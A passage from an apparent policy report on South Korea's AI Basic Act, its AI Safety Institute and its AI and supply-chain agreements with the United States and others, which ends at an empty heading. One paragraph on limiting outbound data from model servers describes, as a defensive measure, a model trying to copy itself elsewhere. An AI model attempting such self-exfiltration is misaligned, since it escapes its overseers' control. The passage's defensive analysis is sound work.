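For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or 0.003 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 30 billion won, a thousand times as much, because its limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of revenue.

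Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it generally does not investigate or fine companies unless there is serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers describe the period differently. Eichen writes that the ministry can still order companies to correct violations, while the Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists corrective orders among the measures the ministry has put off. Both may be right, since the ministry could have the power to issue these orders but choose not to use it during the grace period.

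In the meantime, a software industry association runs a help desk that answers companies' questions about the law. Sim (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* that Amazon Web Services praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a reference for other regulators. As a large cloud company that has to follow the rules, AWS has an interest in gentle enforcement.

The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Some changes applied from 22 January and the rest from 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The changes mainly promote the use of AI. Public bodies now give AI products priority when they buy, and when the government makes policy, it has to consult people who have trouble using AI. The draft of the amended decree included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside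 the Seoul region in this group.

### The Korean, European, Japanese and American rules

| | South Korea | EU | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | In force since January 2026 | Applies in stages since 2025 | In force since 2025 | None at federal level |
| High-stakes uses | Risk plans, explanations, human supervision | Stricter duties, with a delay proposed to as late as December 2027 | Government guidance | Varies by state and sector |
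| AI-generated content | Notices and labels | Notices and labels | Government guidance | Varies by state |
| Very large models | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Safety duties from 10^25 FLOP | No special duties | Voluntary federal testing; California's duties start at 10^26 FLOP |
| Highest penalty | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover | None | None for refusing federal tests; $1 million per violation in California |

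The EU also bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and keeps its highest fines for those uses, whereas South Korea bans none. Japan's law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate abuses and give advice, but it sets no fines.

South Korea's AI law is closest to the EU's in the subjects it regulates, but its light penalties are closer to Japan's approach. Its rules for high-stakes AI began to apply before the EU's, while the EU was discussing a delay. Lee and Nam (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that when the EU began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home but thought that companies with plans abroad would have to prepare.

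### Objections from industry and civil society

Korean internet companies objected within days of the 2024 vote. Their association published a paper on "the paradox of the AI Basic Act", arguing that a law meant to promote the industry could hold it back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The American trade group CCIA (2025) made similar complaints about the draft decree.

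Small firms worry most because they have few lawyers and the Act makes no allowance for size. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98 percent of 101 AI startups said they were not ready to comply. The decree was still a draft then, which partly explains the result. But six months after the law took effect, companies complained that they could not tell which systems were high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

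*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by ITIF, an American think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, criticises the design of the Act. It calls compute thresholds blunt and argues that the government should judge how well AI systems perform, not how much paperwork their makers produce. This is a fair point about the high-impact rules, since a company could complete every document and still run a system that makes bad decisions. But judging performance requires tests, and the Network's joint exercises showed how unreliable these can still be.

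Other critics think the law is too weak. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the ministry used the decree to narrow the law, by adding no new high-impact areas and setting the compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's. The national human rights commission warned that unclear wording would create loopholes. Human rights lawyers cited by Lee said the Act does little for victims. In January 2026, xAI's Grok could turn ordinary photos into sexual images. Under the Act, xAI would have had to label such images and could have been fined up to 30 million won for not doing so, but the people in the photos would have gained nothing. Another Korean law punishes making sexual deepfakes for distribution with up to five years in prison.

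The government has mainly answered that it wants minimal regulation. "We're approaching this from the most basic level of global consensus," said Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister. The decree reduces duplicate work by treating companies as complying with the Act if they meet similar duties under other laws, such as the one on digital medical products. The ministry also planned to help pay for certification and impact assessments. But it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves and kept the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

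The grace period gives companies time, but it does not tell them whether their system is high-impact. It also means the ministry has no real cases to decide. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked in December 2026 for a longer grace period, saying the detailed criteria were still unsettled, as Kim (2026) reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*. Without an extension, the grace period ends in January 2027. Lee instead recommends clear definitions for each sector first, then enforcement in stages with much higher fines. That would address the startups' complaint about vagueness and the civil society complaint about penalties, though the larger companies would be unlikely to welcome it.

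### Korea AISI

Korea AISI opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from its host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). It planned to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the time that the institute was not a regulator and would make sure safety rules did not hold back Korean companies abroad.

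Article 12 of the AI Basic Act later gave the institute its own legal basis. This makes the institute harder to abolish than its American counterpart, but the Act did not make it an enforcement body. Korea AISI's *Organization* lists the institute's three sections: policy and international collaboration, the safety framework (which includes evaluations), and research.

Only six of the institute's staff do technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The countries may count such staff differently, but that would not explain so large a gap. The institute also has much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. In October 2025, Kim had said that a sharp increase in funding for 2026 would expand the institute's testing capacity, according to Yoo's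 *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025).

For 2027, South Korea's science ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust (Park, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). A member of the National Assembly obtained the figures. The safety budget covers the whole field, not just Korea AISI. Some gap is expected because data centres cost far more than evaluators, but a ratio of 224 to 1 leaves little money for evaluating the AI systems they produce.

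South Korea published its first government safety evaluation of an AI model on 29 December 2025. The model, Kanana Essence 1.5 by the Korean internet company Kakao, scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Testers used South Korea's own tools, which are useful because most safety benchmarks are built around English and can miss what is offensive or dangerous in Korean society.

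The comparison itself is less impressive because Llama 3.1, the model Kakao's was compared with, was more than a year old. The Network had already tested a version of it in 2024. The ministry that announced the good result is also responsible for promoting the Korean AI industry. Publishing a result unfavorable to a Korean company would help show that the tests are independent.

Money Today (2026) contrasts American and British work on unreleased models with South Korea's emphasis on publishing evaluation results. Publication has an advantage over secret tests because customers and researchers can see what the testers found. But Korea AISI has only six evaluators, so it could hardly examine every important model before launch, even if developers offered access.

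Much of its other domestic work is explaining AI safety to Korean readers. In 2026 it published a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report and the guide to the EU's Code of Practice. It also issues a quarterly forecast, and Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026) describes how the fourth one works. Staff map which words appear together in news reports and use three measures of how central each word is. For February to April 2026, "governance" came first on all three measures, while the top words in earlier editions, such as "risk" and "regulation", had led on only two. The method tracks what journalists write about, which may help a ministry plan its next rules, but it cannot measure whether AI models have become more dangerous.

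## South Korea's cooperation with the United States and other partners

Korea AISI has only six technical evaluators, so it has to get much of its knowledge of frontier models from foreign institutes and companies. South Korea can offer a lot in return, though mostly from its factories.

### What South Korea brings and what it wants

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and American chip designers such as Nvidia depend on it. In July 2026, Samsung, SK, Naver and Hyundai Motor agreed to work with Nvidia and OpenAI on data centres, AI factories and robots. *한미 빅테크 1천400조원 AI 동맹…반도체·AI공급망 구축 본격화(종합)* (Han, 2026) puts the value of this alliance at 1,400 trillion won, or roughly $930 billion. Most of that is presumably business the companies hope to do over many years.

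Kim Sung-han, a former South Korean national security adviser, argued that month in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* (2026) that South Korea can use its chips, factories and digital infrastructure to help put American innovation to practical use. The country also has its own AI developers, including Naver and Samsung, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Seoul has hosted the second AI summit, the first international AI standards summit and the Network's July 2026 meeting.

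In return, the government wants foreign chips and models and a say in the rules. It has looked beyond Nvidia for chips. The science ministry signed a memorandum with Nvidia's rival AMD in July, and the two plan to set up an AI research centre in South Korea, according to Nam (2026), in *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*. President Lee Jae-myung was in Silicon Valley at about the same time to announce an AI cooperation agenda, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *South Korea unveils AI cooperation agenda as Nvidia partnerships expand*.

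Access to models became more urgent for South Korea after the American export order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) describes how fears of losing foreign models sped up the government's plan for its own cybersecurity model to help defend critical infrastructure. South Korea had wanted a say in the rules before the order. The government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and includes a "global AI initiative" among its 12 fields of work.

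South Korea cannot easily trade its industrial strengths for cooperation on AI safety. Its memory chips belong to companies that want to sell them, so the government could hardly withhold them until an American developer gave Korea AISI early access to a model. The country's industrial importance helps South Korean officials get meetings in Washington, but mostly with officials who handle trade and investment.

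### The technology deal of October 2025

South Korea signed its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States on 29 October 2025, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, according to *US-South Korea Tech Deal* (2025). White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios signed for the United States, and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon signed for South Korea. Like the US-Japan deal signed the day before, it is a memorandum that creates no legal duties and provides no money.

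Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) quotes the agreement's passage on AI, which says the two governments intend to develop "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", promote exports of trusted AI technology, enforce technology protection more strongly and advance "shared work on industry standards". Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also lists safety standards among the plans.

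The White House summarised the part on the two institutes as "refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Korea AISI on "metrology and standards innovation", and used almost the same words for Japan. For an AI institute, metrology covers questions such as how many attempts a model should get at a task and how far to trust an automated judge. Korea AISI could use help with these, especially for tests in Korean. But "refocusing" implies that the partnership previously had a different focus, presumably the risks of advanced models. The summary does not mention joint tests, early access or warnings about dangerous capabilities.

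In Japan a day earlier, Kratsios had said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and called for bilateral agreements instead, according to *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025). South Korea, which has hosted global AI summits and wants to help write international rules, signed for different reasons. Kratsios saw such pacts as a replacement for global governance, but South Korea could use one with Washington alongside wider agreements.

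### What followed the deal

The most substantial work between the two sides since then was a technical exchange on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The US State Department organised it at Korea AISI's offices in Pangyo, south of Seoul, from 26 to 29 January 2026. About 30 of the institute's researchers took part, along with 11 Americans from the State Department, CAISI, and the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

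They first discussed how someone could use AI to spread or misuse such weapons, and spent the most time on biology. They also discussed what changes when a language model becomes an agent that can carry out several steps by itself. The Korean side presented its "AI Risk Mapping", a method for identifying emerging risks and organizing them systematically to support national security. This comes close to the risk model that the Network's members could not agree to require. Officials will speak more freely about this subject in a closed meeting with one ally than in front of nine other members.

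The technology deal did little to bring about the exchange, which followed up a workshop held in Livermore in August 2025, two months before the deal was signed. The deal may still have improved the atmosphere. Early in 2025 the US Department of Energy, which owns both laboratories, had put South Korea on its list of sensitive countries, which brings extra checks on laboratory cooperation. Asia Business Daily reported at the time of the signing that the deal appeared to have eased much of the resulting concern.

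Implementation of the deal has been slow. Bae and Kratsios agreed to set up a working group of officials and experts when they met in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, during the AI summit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). The group will discuss AI, research security, communications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic science. South Korea's science ministry and the US State Department are in charge of it, Digital Today (2026) reported. McKenzie notes that the State Department had abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation earlier in 2025, so the American side may have fewer people to run the group than it once did.

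Cole Donovan, the former official who commented on the Japanese deal, told McKenzie that new projects might have to pass a full review on each side and that results could take years. On that timeline, it is too early to call the deal a failure. Still, CAISI and Britain's institute tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release, while there is no known joint test by CAISI and Korea AISI alone. CAISI evidently has time for joint tests when its partner has enough evaluators to do half the work.

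### The San Francisco talks of November 2026

Kim Jina, South Korea's second vice foreign minister, met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The only detailed account came from Seoul's foreign ministry, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026).

Kim explained the aims of the AI Basic Act and described plans for large projects in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Helberg asked about the projects and the direction of South Korea's AI policy, and suggested more collaboration between companies. They agreed to strengthen cooperation in AI and other advanced industries and to encourage business partnerships in the areas Kim had described. Kim also asked the United States to support South Korean investments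 there and to give reliable entry to the businesspeople who carry them out.

The reported outcomes include nothing on evaluations, the two institutes or the Act, partly because Helberg is responsible for economic affairs and neither official runs a testing body. The day before, Kim had attended a retreat of Pax Silica, the supply-chain group, and she also signed its San Francisco Declaration. But the meeting was a chance to settle how American companies should deal with the Act, whose grace period could end two months later, and it seems to have produced an explanation but no agreement.

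### American complaints about Korean rules

American officials have complained about South Korea's rules for the digital economy since well before the country had an AI law. They object to limits on exporting detailed map data, plans to regulate large online platforms, and security rules that make it hard for foreign cloud companies to serve public bodies. The United States got some of these issues into the technology deal, although the text is about science. According to the White House, the two governments will try to make it easier for technology firms and app platforms to operate, especially by removing barriers to "innovative data hosting architectures". This probably refers to the cloud security rules, which can require a company to keep a public body's data on physically separate servers.

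Two weeks later, the two governments went further in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). They committed to ensure that laws on digital services do not discriminate against American firms or create unnecessary barriers for them. The commitment covers platform rules and the network fees that internet providers want from companies such as Netflix. The same document covers $350 billion of South Korean investment and an American tariff that is generally 15 percent. A dispute about a digital rule can therefore spread to trade in cars and ships, much as disagreements over food and taxes held up the British technology deal.

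American businesses also raised AI policy directly with Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, when the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea met him on 25 November 2026. Apple, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm were among the companies present. The chamber's chairman, James Kim, asked for a "predictable, business-friendly policy environment", according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*. Participants also discussed AI safety and international standards as a basis for trust in AI. In reply, Ha described the government's investment plans and promised more international cooperation, including on safety.

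The law's terms are South Korea's better defense. The law took its compute threshold from California, so no model met the conditions for the special safety duties when it took effect. South Korea has mostly suspended the fines, and the highest is about $20,000, which a company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in about every six seconds. Only foreign companies must appoint a domestic representative, because Korean companies already have someone the ministry can contact.

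The complaint about unclear rules is stronger, because an American supplier of hiring software cannot easily tell whether its product counts as high-impact. However, Korean startups have the same problem and fewer lawyers to help them with it, so this is a flaw in the law rather than discrimination against foreign companies. Washington has a better case on cloud services and map data, where the rules fall harder on foreign companies.

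The trade pressure matters more for what South Korea might do next. Human rights lawyers and others want much higher fines, but an official who proposed them would now have to consider Washington's reaction as well as Korean industry's. The White House presents the technology deals as a way to "align regulatory and standards approaches". So far, that has meant lighter rules, which may suit the ministry, since it already wanted minimal regulation.

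### The memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic

Korea AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June 2026, five days after the American export order cut off every foreign user's access to Anthropic's models, although officials had been preparing the memorandum for months. It extends an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the science ministry and follows two rounds of talks between a vice minister and OpenAI executives, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.

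The two sides agreed on three kinds of work:

- They will share knowledge and good practice on safety evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields.
- They will exchange technical information to help develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and Korean society.
- They will keep working towards evaluations that other countries can use too.

IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that South Korea and OpenAI still had to hold a working-level meeting to settle the details of their agreement. South Korea's science ministry stressed that the country was the fourth to reach such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, and expected it to strengthen South Korea's position in international work on AI risks.

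Some of the four agreements are more useful than others. OpenAI gave the American and British institutes o1 to test before its release in 2024, whereas the terms announced for South Korea concern methods and include no promise of access to any model. They resemble those in Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), a memorandum from 29 May under which that institute and OpenAI will "explore opportunities for cooperation" and exchange views. If OpenAI tells Korea AISI how it writes a test for biological weapons, the institute can write a better test in Korean, but it may still have to wait for a model's launch before running it.

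Park Jong-jin also describes hopes that OpenAI will help South Korea apply its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To apply it, the ministry needs figures that developers seldom publish. A company that shared them could be giving the ministry evidence that the law's safety duties apply to it. That is a lot to expect from a memorandum, and a company could withhold the figures without breaking any promise.

The science ministry signed a separate memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that the two will study how AI affects cyberattack and defence, evaluate safety and misuse risks in a Korean-language context, and red-team autonomous agents by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is more practical than exchanging views, and the Network's agent exercise showed that such tests depend heavily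 on people who know the language. That week, however, Anthropic could not legally let South Koreans use its best models. The plan for a domestic cybersecurity model suggests that the government understood that a memorandum with a company could do little about this restriction.

### Japan, the EU and other partners

The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The meeting came surprisingly late, given that both had taken part in the Network since 2024 and their offices are about two hours apart by air. Akinai (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, notes that Japan AISI's international work had until then focused on its American and British counterparts and on American companies.

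On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems. The Japanese side described trials in health care and robotics, as well as its work on data and on checking whether products meet requirements. On the second day, Japan AISI explained JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight groups work on subjects including bias, false information, jailbreaks, information leaks and agents. The Korean side introduced its method for red-teaming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

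These skills complement each other. The detailed example in the red-teaming guide that Japan AISI published in 2024 and revised in 2025 covers only text, so the Korean method could fill a gap. Both institutes also have to test models in languages that most benchmarks were not designed for, and the Network's multilingual exercise revealed problems in both Japanese and Korean. By translating each other's questions, the institutes could learn whether a weakness is specific to one language or appears in both.

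The workshop did not commit them to do this. Japan AISI described its purpose as building a basis for continuing to share information, and announced no signed text, joint project or follow-up date. The two countries' foreign ministries had held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo on 5 February, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026). Disputes over history have often interrupted relations between the two countries, so regular contact between technical staff has some value in itself, but it has not yet produced a test.

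The EU announced greater collaboration on AI with South Korea on 10 June 2026, according to Scott's account of how allies are trying to depend less on a few American companies. No reported term obliges either side to run a joint test or accept the other's paperwork. South Korean law already helps companies more in practice, because they can reuse a comparable rights assessment from the EU when they assess a high-impact system in South Korea. A medical software firm in Seoul would gain much more from the collaboration if European authorities accepted its Korean documents in return, but they would have reason to hesitate while South Korea is hardly enforcing its own rules.

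South Korea has also made two agreements with smaller groups of partners. On 2 November 2025, it signed a memorandum on digital cooperation with Singapore, which Digital Policy Alert (2025) classifies under AI. The two countries promised to cooperate more closely and explore setting up a joint committee. In June 2026, a South Korean standards body joined its counterparts from Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada in an agreement on "pre-standardization", the preparatory work done before ISO or IEC begins on a standard. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the five bodies plan joint workshops, technical reports and pilot projects on concepts and test methods.

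The standards agreement may be the most useful of these. If all five countries take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI and agree on a subject beforehand, they can together name enough experts to staff a new project, and the draft can start from their text. They would still need many other votes to pass it, including some from countries not allied with the United States.

### Is South Korea a bridge?

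South Korean officials often present the country as a bridge between the advanced democracies and other countries. The claim is plausible because South Korea became rich within living memory, trades heavily with China and depends on the United States for its defence. A fair test is whether it has brought governments into an arrangement they would otherwise have stayed out of.

South Korea's summits offer some evidence that it can bring a wide range of countries together. The 2024 Seoul ministerial statement had signatories from the Gulf and Africa as well as the usual democracies. South Korea also hosted APEC in 2025, when the group, whose members include both the United States and China, adopted an AI initiative. But China did not sign the 2024 Seoul texts, although it signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Paris. South Korea was not solely responsible for this, since it was only a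 co-host and the Seoul texts dealt more closely with severe risks than the Paris declaration did. Still, the Seoul summit shows that good relations with many countries are not enough to get them to sign a demanding text.

Since then, Korea AISI has worked with the United States, Japan and an American company, and the standards agreement is with four countries that already belong to the Network. None of these agreements brings in a government from outside the usual group of partners. South Korea is better described as a good host, which is useful because the meetings need one and the US government has lost interest in most of the global ones.

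South Korea can more plausibly claim to connect the American and European approaches. Its AI law covers much the same subjects as the EU's, but uses California's compute threshold and sets low penalties. A company that complies with it has done part of the work of complying with the EU's law, and American officials have little in it to object to. This compromise could appeal to other countries that want an AI law but fear a trade dispute. So far, though, neither the EU nor the United States has changed a rule because of South Korea's example.

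### Washington, Beijing or both

South Koreans disagree about how much room their country should keep for work with China. In *U.S.-South Korea Relations in 2026* (2026), KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, expected a year of "careful diplomatic balancing", in which the government would strengthen its alliances while gaining flexibility. At a Korea Times roundtable on 28 October 2026, which Nam (2026) reported in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*, several experts discussed what such a balance would look like for AI.

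Kim Sung-han, who had argued for the American alliance in July, wanted to separate consumer AI from technology with national security uses. In his view, South Korea could work with China on consumer AI but should not work with it on the most advanced AI that could serve military purposes or lead to artificial general intelligence. He wanted the presidential office and the White House to agree on the boundary, since any project with China might otherwise violate American export controls.

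Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, estimated that the United States has 50 percent of the world's ability to develop frontier models and China has 40 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent, he said, "with each country claiming to be No. 3". These are one expert's rough guesses, but they suggest that South Korea would still be far behind the two leaders if it achieved its ambition to be a top-three power. Lim thought that American efforts to exclude China from supply chains would help South Korean makers of memory chips, power equipment and energy storage. He also warned that China could retaliate, as it did when it restricted tourism and Korean businesses after South Korea decided to host THAAD, an American missile defence system.

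Lee Jun-seok, a National Assembly member from the small Reform Party, warned against shutting China out to gain closer ties with Washington. His main argument was cost, because Chinese models are much cheaper to run. A small manufacturer checking thousands of product photos a day may not care which country the model comes from.

The case for closer alignment is that South Korea cannot replace American chips and frontier models, and that a government Washington trusts should be the first to regain access after a cut-off. Experience in 2026 only weakly supports this. Britain is a closer intelligence partner than South Korea could become, yet its institute lost early access for 17 days. Close ties may improve a country's chances of access but do not guarantee it. By contrast, once a South Korean company has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, the model stays on its computers whatever either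 government later decides.

That does not make it safe to use. Kim's distinction between consumer and security technology is hard to apply to models, because the same DeepSeek model can answer a shopper's questions and help a hacker. Restricting where people may use a model would work better. For example, South Korea could keep Chinese models out of power stations and government networks but let shops use them. Korea AISI would then have to test the models that Korean companies run, including Chinese ones. The United States would have little reason to object to this testing, since CAISI tests Chinese models too.

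The harder question in Kim's proposal is who sets the limits on cooperation with China. If South Korea has to clear each kind of cooperation with Washington, American officials will in effect decide how far it can work with China, and they have changed their own limits several times in 2026. If South Korea does not ask, one of its companies could discover after signing a contract that it has broken American export law. Consultation is safer for the companies, but publishing limits agreed by both governments would serve the country better, because South Korea could then hold Washington to them as well.

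## Joint protection of AI technology and supply chains

The declaration that South Korea's vice foreign minister signed in San Francisco in November 2026 is mainly about protecting technology. Its ten signatories want to protect the AI supply chain, from refined minerals to finished models, from hostile actors and keep it available to one another. The summits and the Network began instead with concern about the harm an AI system could do.

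### Safety and technology security

To keep an AI system from doing harm, a developer has to find out what it can do, limit what users can get from it and be able to stop it. Technology security instead deals with theft, diversion and loss of supply. For example, a spy may copy a model's weights, or a dealer may buy AI chips for a data centre in one country and then ship them to a buyer that export controls exclude. A government that dominates the refining of a mineral may also stop selling it, causing a shortage at a chip factory abroad.

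Countries can succeed at protecting AI technology and supply chains without making AI systems safer, and vice versa. A developer could keep its model weights fully secure and still sell a service that helps customers hack hospitals. A second supplier of a scarce mineral makes chip production more reliable but does not change how AI models behave.

The two concerns overlap when somebody steals a dangerous model. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is fit for public use largely because of its classifiers. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to run the classifiers, so CAISI's and UK AISI's tests of them would not apply to the stolen copy. Tests of the model without its classifiers would still be useful, because they show how much damage a theft could do and therefore how much a company should spend on preventing one. In their Seoul pledges, the companies accordingly included the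 security of unreleased weights among their safeguards.

Some security measures also help against loss of control. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which somebody could copy in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the servers that store the model, the same copy takes 33 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit works equally well against a spy and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, one of the dangers ministers described in Seoul.

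In other cases the aims conflict. Outside testers find faults that a developer has missed, but each additional tester is another place from which a model could leak. This risk was part of the American argument for making UK AISI wait. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but its developer cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, signed its declaration with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards.

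NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration in full. The signatories encourage joint work on the whole AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They also want to reduce "coercive dependencies", cooperate on investment security, and coordinate how they enforce their own rules against access by "countries or entities of concern". The text names no such country. It does not use the word "safety" or mention testing models. The closest reference is a line recognising that "trustworthy systems" are essential to the members' security and prosperity.

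The declaration is not legally binding, as the European Commission confirmed when the EU joined, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The members had promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Within six months of the declaration, the American export order of June 2026 cut their citizens off from Anthropic's best models along with everyone else, and none of the members could use the declaration to regain access. Asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

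By then the group had grown to 24 members. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature on 25 June as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". French critics, according to Tao, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The declaration's wording has softened a little as membership has widened. In the copy that the Lithuanian government published, members want to reduce "excessive" dependencies instead of "coercive" ones.

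At the June summit in Washington, 35 governments also signed a looser text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. The text contains nothing on government testing of models. Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He had earlier promised that the United States would resist the reach of foreign "censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

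Washington then considered asking for more loyalty than either text requires. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises an August Reuters report on a draft letter to the 35 governments. The draft included the warning "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," meaning that a country should not also join China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan, whose minerals matter to chipmakers, had joined both. It was unclear when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would revise it first.

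Pax Silica had produced few practical results by mid-2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists a training initiative with Stanford University, a cargo-tracking pilot in Panama, a planned industrial hub in the Philippines and an investment fund that was still looking for early successes. Critics have called the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and have asked why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best available way to secure the AI supply chain, because no country, including the United States, can secure every part alone. This is a good reason to have such a group, but it does not show whether Pax Silica will build anything.

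### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were due to sign within days, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

The signatories agreed on what they want to protect, which the first declaration had left vague. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications,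 energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The technique for stacking layers of high-bandwidth memory would presumably count as a sensitive technology. So would a frontier model's weights, since they are software that a rival's armed forces might want. The port that ships the memory chips would presumably count as critical infrastructure.

The governments promise to safeguard these assets together, diversify their suppliers, respond to economic coercion and supply disruptions, and enforce their national protections more strongly. They also propose five working groups. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI, and in plainer language the groups' subjects are:

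1. policy frameworks that favour innovation;
2. the use of AI in important economic sectors;
3. cooperation along the supply chain, from raw materials to software;
4. "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security;
5. the security and resilience of AI technology.

The declaration adds no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Each government therefore still relies on its own export, investment and customs law. Suppose a South Korean company sells memory chips to a distributor in Singapore, and American officials suspect that the distributor will pass them to a banned buyer. The three governments now share an idea of why the chips matter and perhaps have a working group where they can compare information. But only South Korea's export rules or Singapore's customs rules can stop the shipment.

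Detailed accounts of the declaration mention no model tests, risk thresholds or reporting of AI accidents. The group on security and resilience could take up some of this work, since a government cannot tell which models most need protection without knowing what they can do. The group on policy frameworks could hinder it by giving American officials another place to object to their partners' AI rules.

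### Who pays

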